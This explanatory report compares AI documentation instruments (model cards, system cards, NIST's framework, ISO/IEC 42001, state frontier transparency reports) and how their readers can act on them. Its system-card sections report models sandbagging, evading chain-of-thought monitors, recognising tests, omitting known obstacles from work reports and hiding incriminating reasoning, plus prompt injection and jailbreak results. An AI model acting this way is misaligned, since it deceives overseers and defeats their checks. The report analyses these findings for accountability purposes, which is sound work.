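# Model cards, system cards, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier transparency reports compared by purpose and audience

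## The five instruments and the questions used to compare them

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on several instruments to show what the technology does and how they manage its risks. Five of the main ones are the model card, the system card, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the transparency report that some US states now require from developers of the most capable models.

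Buyers can easily confuse these instruments. For example, an employer shopping for software that ranks job applicants might receive a system card for the AI inside the product, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a statement that the vendor aligns with the NIST framework. The system card describes tests and safeguards, and is usually written by the company that built the AI, which may not be the vendor. The certificate records an outside body's finding that an organisation runs its AI work according to a set of requirements, and a company with bad ranking software could hold a valid one. The statement of alignment is usually the vendor's own assessment. The employer could mistake all three for independent safety checks, and could read them all without learning whether the software ranks the employer's own applicants fairly.

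The model card is the oldest of the five. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a short structured document on one model's intended uses, test results and limits. A model, in this sense, is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Meta introduced its system cards in 2022 to explain how several models work together in a product, and OpenAI and other developers now use the name for long documents on the risks, safety tests and safeguards of a major release. NIST issued its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In December of that year the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for a "management system": the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls an activity. (A management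 system is not an AI system, and the shared word doesn't help.)

The frontier transparency report is the newest of the five instruments. California's governor signed the law behind it, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a report with each new release of a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

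### Model, system, organisation

One reason to document a system separately from its model is that even an accurate model card can leave a buyer with little idea of how the finished product behaves. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected more than 1,440 public comments on AI accountability and published its conclusions in March 2024. One chapter, *AI System Disclosures* (2024), cites Meta's reasoning that the same kind of image classifier can be part of a tool that flags harmful posts or one that recommends posts to users, so a document about the classifier alone gives an incomplete picture of either tool. OpenAI told the agency that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

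The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are even further removed from the product, because they deal with how people in an organisation assign responsibility, assess risks and review their decisions. Doing these things well presumably helps, but it is evidence about the company's conduct, and someone still has to test the software.

The frontier transparency report combines the model and developer levels. A developer publishes it for one model, but a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its frontier AI framework. That framework is a published account of how the developer handles such risks across all its frontier models. Both duties are in the statute, which AGORA, an online archive, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

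The instruments also differ in legal force. Nobody has to write a model card or follow the NIST framework unless a particular law or contract requires it. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) quotes a joint US and EU roadmap that calls the framework voluntary and "not a compliance mechanism". ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but an organisation can ask an outside body to certify that its management system meets the standard. The law requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports.

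A document's title doesn't always show which of those degrees of force applies. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, explicitly including a system card or model card. A single PDF can therefore be mostly a voluntary system card, with a few pages that serve as the legally required transparency report.

### Who needs which information

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, often one it bought. In the hiring example, the deployer is the employer and the affected people are the job applicants.

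The employer, the developer and the applicant each lack information that another party has. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) gives a hiring example in which an employer might need to know whether the population data behind the software resemble its own pool of applicants. The developer may know little about where its model is used, and can make inaccurate claims as a result. An applicant may not know that software did any ranking, which makes it hard to use any legal rights they have.

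Auditors, regulators and outside researchers read the same documents but have different powers. An auditor checks an organisation's claims against evidence. A regulator can demand information and, under some laws, seek penalties. An outside researcher can test the model independently if the developer allows enough access. NTIA distinguishes information that companies "push" out, such as reports and cards, from information that others "pull" by examining the system directly, and it recommends a mix of the two. The distinction matters because readers can't tell from a card alone whether its test results are right.

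People who work on these documents disagree about who the reader is. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, had a model's prospective user in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery wanted artifacts for experts and trained members of the community. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted them to suit the "average person". Researchers at Berkeley complained that long model and system cards, though important, were not serving users or affected communities. NTIA proposed offering the same information at several levels of detail, from something like a food label to technical material for experts, with some shared confidentially with government.

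### When disclosure leads to action

Governments required companies to publish facts about themselves long before AI. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines when such policies work, using eighteen examples, fifteen from the United States and three international. It describes a cycle that stops if any step fails: an organisation discloses something, readers take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its own behaviour.

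Their main finding is that information works when it fits into a decision people already make. It must be valuable to them, which includes having a real choice. It must also suit their routine, arriving in a usable format when and where they make the decision, and they must be able to understand it.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example. In 1998, Los Angeles County began posting health inspection results in restaurant windows as an A, B or C. Diners see the grade while still deciding where to eat, and the letters are familiar from school. Jin and Leslie, the economists who first studied the grades, found that inspection scores rose, customers began responding to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness.

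The hospital finding was wrong, or at least the data don't support it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was due to fall anyway. The same apparent effect also showed up in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. An earlier version of the work, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2017), reported that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. The grades may therefore have improved health, but nobody has shown that they did.

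A letter grade can also suit the diner's decision well and still carry poor information. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly all restaurants get an A, and that a good score in New York is a poor predictor of how clean the kitchen will be later. Fung and colleagues allow for this problem in principle, since they distinguish policies that only change behaviour from policies that achieve their purpose. The Los Angeles grades are decent evidence of changed behaviour but weak evidence that the policy achieved its purpose.

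Diners can walk away, but people who read a disclosure often need somebody else to fix the problem. US employers must give workers safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but the employer decides which chemicals to buy. In one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets' contents. Better writing would help with that, but many workers would still find it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to buy different chemicals.

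Food labels show the same split, with a better result. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality* recounts that manufacturers substantially reformulated their products to cut trans fats after US labelling requirements took effect on 1 January 2006. Shoppers who never read a label also got the reformulated products. Label design seems to matter. In the systematic review *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, almost all the studies of labels that help shoppers interpret the numbers, for instance with traffic-light colours, found some reformulation, while the two studies of labels without such help found none.

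AI documentation tends to name its readers but not who should act on it. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, a guide from a project that promotes its own card, tabulates ten kinds of AI document. It has columns for who fills out each one and for its primary audience, but none for who should act on the contents. NTIA says, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." The agency treats disclosure as an input to accountability, whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and whether customers can use the information when they buy.

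### What makes a document usable

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues) proposes that documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Comparable documents share a format, so readers can compare models. Legible documents make sense to their intended audience, actionable ones have practical value for that audience, and robust ones stay up to date.

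Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that the principles conflict with each other. A data scientist may want performance metrics, while a compliance officer may want to know the licence and the origin of the data, and an affected consumer may want to know about the system's biases. Writing a separate document for each reader makes comparison harder, but a single document that serves them all is long.

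NTIA found that developers' disclosures were hard to compare. Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 4.5 percent from the code-hosting site GitHub. The card for its successor, Llama 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader cannot tell from such an omission whether the developer was hiding the detail, did not know it, or thought it unimportant.

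Even a document that meets all four principles can fail in the way the chemical data sheets did. A job applicant could receive a clear, current, comparable summary of the ranking software's error rates and still have no option except to apply elsewhere. The same summary is far more useful to the employer, who can refuse to buy the software.

### The six questions

These differences suggest six questions to ask of any of the instruments:

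1. What does it describe: a model, a system or an organisation's way of working?
2. Who writes it?
3. Who reads it?
4. Who has to act on it?
5. What prompts an update?
6. What follows if it is false or missing?

The organisation that a document describes is usually also its author, and has a stake in the result. According to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), companies and agencies always have compelling reasons to keep much of what they know confidential. An organisation's omissions therefore deserve as much attention as its claims, even when those claims are honest.

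Updates matter because developers keep changing AI systems after release, which can make a card inaccurate within months. NTIA wants continuous updating. Developers don't have to update voluntary model cards, but SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also review their frontier AI frameworks at least once a year.

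SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Civil penalties are up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). A single maximum penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large under the law.

A penalty for false statements also requires someone who can detect them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Illinois adds annual audits by independent third parties, who check whether a developer follows its own published framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York initially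 passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it from the law during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced.

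## Model cards, proposed in 2018 for people who choose and use a model

In 2018 a company could build a product on someone else's trained model without learning where that model worked and where it failed. Developers had no standard way to record this, and their documentation contained little of it. Flaws came to light after release, when people complained about bad results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for some groups, including darker-skinned women.

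Other industries had already dealt with similar problems. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets on how each part performs under different test conditions. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and her eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed a comparable document for models, a card of one or two pages to accompany each release.

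"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven kinds of reader. Five of them build, choose or adapt models: machine learning practitioners, developers of competing models, programmers who use a model's output in a product, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, and technically minded people who want to adjust a model. The other two are policymakers and the people a model affects, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A two-page card has little room to serve all seven groups, and the proposed contents suit the five technical groups better.

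### What goes on a card

The authors suggest nine sections, which developers can adapt to the model.

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions. The version number lets readers match known bugs to the right model.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. The authors took the idea of out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "for use on black-and-white images only".
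3. Factors: anything that might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera, or the lighting. The developer names the factors that probably matter and the factors it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.
4. Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures. If the model produces a score, this section also gives the threshold at which a score becomes a "yes".
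5. Evaluation data: which datasets the developer used for testing and why, preferably public ones that other people can use too.
6. Training data: the same details where possible. The authors accept that training data may be proprietary, in which case they want at least the basic distribution of groups in it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
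8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible effects on health or safety, likely harms, and what the developer did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data.

For the two data sections, a card can point to a "datasheet", a separate document describing a dataset's origin and contents. Timnit Gebru, one of the nine authors, had proposed datasheets with other colleagues earlier in 2018.

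### Results for each group of people

The most demanding part of the proposal is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each relevant group and combination of groups instead of only an overall average.

Here is a made-up example. A developer tests its hiring software on 1,000 qualified applicants and counts how many the software wrongly rejects.

| Qualified applicants | Number tested | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
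|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |
| Men | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Women | 400 | 34 | 8.5% |
| Under 50 | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| 50 and over | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| Women aged 50 and over | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The software rejects 40 percent of qualified older women, but only 4 percent of qualified people in every other combination of sex and age. Older women make up only 5 percent of the test group, so their results have little effect on the average. An employer who saw only the average would think the software rejects about 6 percent of qualified people. Results by sex alone or by age alone suggest a problem, but neither shows how severe it is.

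Mitchell and colleagues call results for a single characteristic "unitary" and results for combinations "intersectional". They illustrate the difference with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges reasoned that General Motors could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men.

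"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends confidence intervals because error rates for small groups are uncertain. With 20 errors among 50 older women, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 28 to 54 percent, so the problem is clearly real. With 2 errors among 5 women, the error rate is still 40 percent, but the interval runs from about 12 to 77 percent. A developer who wants to report on small groups has to find more test data for them.

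The choice of which error to report also matters. The table counts false negatives, meaning qualified people the software turned down. An employer with plenty of applicants might hardly notice those and care more about false positives, the unqualified people who got through. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" makes the same point about surveillance, where the people watching may worry most about missed detections and the people being watched may worry most about false alarms. It recommends that developers report all the error types and explain which ones they prioritised.

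Someone also has to decide which group each person belongs to. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" favors labels people chose for themselves, or labels the dataset clearly marks as someone else's perception.

### The paper's two example cards

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports test results by age and gender on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more of the real smiles among men overall. The paper concludes that the model may not suit a diverse audience, and that it works best where finding a smile matters more than noticing the absence of one, as in an app that picks out fun moments. The card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs judged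 faces by appearance and could not know what anyone felt.

The smile card has no results by race or skin type because no public dataset of smiles had those labels. It could not have revealed the kind of failure that Buolamwini found. The card lists this gap under its caveats, so readers at least know that nobody tested for it.

The other card covers a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The authors tested two versions on artificial sentences, swapping in terms for groups that are often attacked. Version 1 did badly on several of these terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. Version 5 performed much more evenly. A card at the original launch might have helped Jigsaw find the problem earlier, and the difference between versions shows why each release needs a new card. According to the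 card, the classifier is not intended for fully automated moderation, and the artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

### What developers filled in on Hugging Face

Google now uses the name "model card" for much longer documents on its Gemini models, but the original format spread widely through Hugging Face, where a card is a text file in the model's folder. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111, or 42.8 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

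The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search will miss some information under unusual headings, but that probably can't explain a gap this large. Developers usually described how they had made a model, but much less often how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give averages over the whole test set and mostly left out disaggregated evaluation, the core of the 2018 proposal.

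Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text about carbon emissions that model-building software had inserted automatically.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card affects a model's downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and one of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each in about 40 minutes. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

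They added the cards in two batches, with different results. In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10.6 to 47.5 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as the 2.4 percent in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it's hard to see why it would hide the effect in only one of them. The experiment is too small to settle whether cards raise downloads.

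Downloads are also a strange measure of a model card's success, because a good card reduces them when it shows people that the model doesn't suit their needs. The experiment could not show whether anyone chose a more suitable model.

These figures are now out of date. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than two million models and datasets on Hugging Face and similar platforms.

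### What cards still leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with the documentation that ethics guidelines call for. They analysed 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies of model cards and ten cards, and drew up a list of 43 requirements. They picked five of the cards at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, which should, if anything, make model cards look better than they typically are.

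Even so, the five praised cards between them covered only 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones together covered 11. All ten described the quality of the training, the data or the results, and almost all described the intended uses. None explained how a person could interpret or override an individual prediction, and the cards contained almost nothing on fairness. One card reported an audit, and one gave direct contact details for the developers. The researchers suspect that developers may see cards as marketing.

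Some of the shortfall comes from the template, since the 2018 proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. IBM's FactSheets, a related format that documents a whole AI system, cover 24. They include the steps a supplier takes to keep a system accurate over time, which the original model card leaves out. The 43 requirements are also demanding for a document about a model alone. One is how users learn that they are dealing with an AI, which often depends on the deployer's product.

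A newer count, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), covers 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90 percent had evaluation metrics, the model's architecture and its computing requirements. About 60 percent mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20 percent dealt with interpretability, meaning how people can understand what the model does. The evaluation figure isn't comparable with the 15 percent from three years earlier, because Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, however obscure the model, while the newer sample is a small selection across different types of model. The lack of out-of-scope uses is more worrying than the lack of interpretability, because the original template included them and they take only a few sentences to write.

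Several research groups now want AI to write model cards. Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft them from research papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained little on the subject. Software can gather a developer's scattered documentation, but it can't supply results for tests that haven't been run.

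### Readers who are not engineers

A complete card can still be useless to someone who can't understand it. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a proposal for the Aspen Strategy Group (a US policy forum), Brooks, Huang and Mace argue that existing cards suit engineers but are largely incomprehensible to everyone else. They quote Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which describes an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". Their own version explains in ordinary words that the model predicts text from the relationships between words, and that its training data came from the internet. This is easier to read, but a legislator would learn only roughly how any chatbot works, not what Llama 3.1 gets wrong.

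Their other example is stronger. In 2023 a study found child sexual abuse material in an image dataset from LAION, a nonprofit whose data many developers use. A model trained on LAION data had over a million downloads from Hugging Face in September 2024. Its card did not mention the finding and gave only a general warning that the data could lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". Plainer language would not have fixed that omission.

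Brooks and colleagues propose a separate policy card with six parts: the model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance before and after deployment, its known limitations, its effects on society, and comparable models from other countries. They want Congress to authorise NIST to design the template. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, but a federal agency could require a card as a condition of its contracts.

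This proposal is less useful to people affected by a model, since none of the six parts covers how to complain. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people could use the cards to pursue remedies, but none of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined explained how to contest a harmful result.

Interactive cards are another response to the criticism. Anamaria Crisan and colleagues developed them in 2022, and according to Zhang and colleagues they helped users understand how a model behaves. The 2018 paper had already suggested a slider for the decision threshold. With a slider, the employer in the hiring example could try a more lenient cut-off and see how the error rate for older women changed. The developer would still have to supply the results for older women.

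### NIST's draft standard

Even engineers struggle to compare cards when each developer uses its own format. One commenter told NTIA that the lack of a standard reporting framework was among the greatest barriers to AI accountability. NIST has been working on a standard for documenting models and datasets. It published an *Extended Outline* in September 2025 and a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026.

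NIST took comments on this initial public draft until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision might be the final one. It will then submit the text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, which may propose it as an ISO/IEC project. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers start documenting early, ask readers what they need, and focus on information those readers will want to act on. Developers can write different versions for different audiences, though keeping them all up to date takes more work. The draft also calls for machine-readable documents, which would make models easier to search and compare.

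The standard requires much less than it recommends. In the basic template for models, the only mandatory field is the one that identifies the model. Intended use, training and evaluation are optional, so a developer could publish little more than a name and version number and correctly claim to conform. NIST also offers a more detailed default profile, which recommends evaluation results but does not require them. Even in that profile, results by group, out-of-scope uses and third-party evaluations are optional. An industry or a government agency could write a stricter profile that makes these fields mandatory, and the standard's practical value may depend on whether anyone does.

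The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, responded to the 2025 outline by asking for guidance on whole systems and more attention to governance, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The 2026 draft recommends a governance field but still leaves out systems, on the grounds that documentation practices for them are less mature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the 2025 outline put too much emphasis on material more relevant to audits than to public documentation.

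### Who can act on a card

A developer choosing a model to build on can compare two cards and pick the one with better results for the people the developer expects to serve. This only works if both cards report results for those people from similar tests. A deployer can use a card to rule out a use. For example, a newspaper that read the card for Jigsaw's classifier could keep human moderators instead of letting the software delete comments by itself. The employer in the hiring example could buy the software but have a person check every rejection.

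The card doesn't oblige them to do any of this. A deployer can read that a use is out of scope and go ahead anyway, unless a licence, contract or law prohibits it. The developer can leave out the results for older women, and the employer may never realise they are missing. Liang and colleagues point out that cards aren't peer reviewed as scientific papers are. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended using cards alongside third-party audits and adversarial testing.

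## System cards, from explaining a product to justifying a release

Since 2022, the term "system card" has been used for three different kinds of document. Meta used it for explanations of how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. Two academics used it for an auditor's scorecard. OpenAI used it for the document it publishes alongside a new model, which is what most people in the field now mean by the term.

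### An explanation, a scorecard and a release document

Meta's first card, in early 2022, covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Several models contribute to that ranking, and the card explained the whole process. The system gathers recent posts from accounts a person follows, predicts how the person will respond to each, and puts the most promising ones first. Meta later extended the idea to search, Reels and other features, and *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 of these cards. Meta wrote them for ordinary users, and they cover the signals behind a ranking and the settings people can change. They can help a user who dislikes their feed to adjust it, but an explanation of how a ranking works doesn't show that it works well.

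Also in 2022, Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed a system card for AI that helps make decisions in public policy, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They drew up a grid of 56 criteria, with rows for the data, the model, the code and the whole system, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Unlike Meta's and OpenAI's cards, theirs starts from an audit. An auditor works through the criteria, and the card shows the outcome to people who have to hold the system to account.

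OpenAI's first system card accompanied DALL-E 2, its image generator, in April 2022. OpenAI said model cards and system cards had inspired the document, which described the filters on prompts and uploaded pictures, the limits on who could use the preview, and remaining problems, including a tendency to over-represent people who looked white. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, covered dangers in much more depth. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful output from the model, and OpenAI compared an early version's answers with those of the version it launched.

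That comparison gave the system card a new purpose. Meta was explaining a product already in use, while OpenAI was arguing that its product was fit to release. The most important readers were now people who could judge that argument.

### Why the model alone was not enough

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat repeat a common comparison of a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a car. What people can do with a model depends on its tools, the filters that check requests and answers, and the rules about who gets access.

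OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a product that combined a model with a remote web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A malicious web page might trick a chatbot into giving a bad answer, but it could trick an agent with access to someone's files into misusing them. OpenAI limited the terminal's network access and added safeguards against the risks of allowing that access.

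Filters can matter just as much. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the outside evaluator SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test asked for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
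|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| External filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| External filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as released to the public | 100% |

All four rows describe "GPT-6.2 Astra", so a document that gave only one of these figures without the configuration could be accurate but badly misleading. The refusal rate also doesn't show that the first version sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and carried on helping. This reduces the direct risk, although SecureBio warned that a user might apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

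### The GPT-6.2 card: capability tests and thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the same day as the two models it describes, Astra for the hardest work and Sol for everyday use. The card begins with an overview and a section on OpenAI's own use of the models. The next section, the "preparedness assessment", covers the tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Chapters on the models' behaviour and alignment follow.

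The preparedness assessment covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The biological part takes up pages 7 to 22 of the PDF. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of the biological tests. In one, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have read the answers online. With only 21 results, the test can detect only large differences between models, and OpenAI calls it exploratory.

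Another test came from an outside group, Sequitur Research. The model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, recovering from its own mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for a worrying result. No score could therefore have counted against this release, though the test may still be useful for tracking progress.

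OpenAI compares the evidence with the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for severe risks. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, at all levels of severity, and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

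OpenAI rated the two models as follows.

| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave the company credit for admitting this. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating for biology, but he wasn't confident, partly because a model might do badly on purpose.

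That worry, known as sandbagging, affects every rating in the table. A high score shows that a model can do something, but a low score might only mean that it didn't do it during the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the previous model, reports that when testers instructed the model to underperform and evade monitoring, it could do so undetected. That is much weaker evidence than catching a model sandbagging unprompted. Still, OpenAI's ratings of "High" and "below High" are best read as minimum estimates of what these models can do.

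### Safeguards and alignment tests

The safeguards chapter starts with threat models, which describe how someone might cause harm and where OpenAI could stop them. It then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), filters that run while people use the model, and security controls. Alongside the defences against biological weapons, the chapter has a section on distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers, which is partly a commercial concern.

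OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance got worse during development, and that the company responded by changing where the models refuse high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly solved the problem.

The previous model's card gives a clearer example of how to read a safeguard result. It covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent follows them instead of its user. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23 percent. Successful attacks therefore fell from about 377 in 10,000 to 21, an 18-fold improvement, and OpenAI concluded that this was its most robust model so far. Suppose an employer has an agent read CVs, and some applicants hide a line telling it to rank them first. The newer model is a much safer choice, but some attacks still succeeded in the tests, and real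 applicants can keep trying new wording.

Alignment tests instead measure whether the model does what its developer and users intend when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. Customers can use that finding by checking what the agent did instead of relying on its summary.

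Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Mowshowitz responded to the second result with "holy hell", although he called it "the expected baseline".

These two findings affect how far readers can trust the other alignment scores. In September OpenAI had reported a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI took this as evidence of better alignment, and it probably is. But the same card reports that the model had become less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the drop could come from behaviour that is harder to see.

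Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about GPT-6.2. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, while the models take on harder and riskier work. On that view, a new model with the same scores as the old one is a regression. OpenAI's overview describes the performance as similar, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the scores.

### Outside testing and the decision to release

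SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. The main finding was that the model refused 2.1 percent of requests with external filters off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the same test. The filters would have blocked these requests in the public product, but users sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

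SecureBio also tested the model's knowledge. An early version scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts, and roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did worse than Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio concluded that it was highly capable but not a distinct step up. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what it knows, not how much it would help a member of the public.

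Not all outside testing produces results that others can examine. OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards and try to get ideas from it for new biological threats. It published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, but withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means readers have only the opinion of two unnamed experts, as quoted by the company whose model they tested.

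Under OpenAI's framework, a model that crosses a threshold can still be released if stronger safeguards are in place, and OpenAI decides whether they are strong enough. For GPT-6.2, the company stated that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and had tightened its internal security against both human misuse and misaligned models. Being stronger than earlier safeguards doesn't show that they are strong enough for the risk, which is what the release decision depends on. Mowshowitz thought the steps on self-improvement were "not nothing", but he did not expect them to be enough if it mattered most.

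### Why the labels mislead

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the term "system card", while Microsoft calls its version a Transparency Note. Google's equivalent is called a model card. Its model cards for Gemini cover much of what a system card does, including safety tests and assessments of severe risks.

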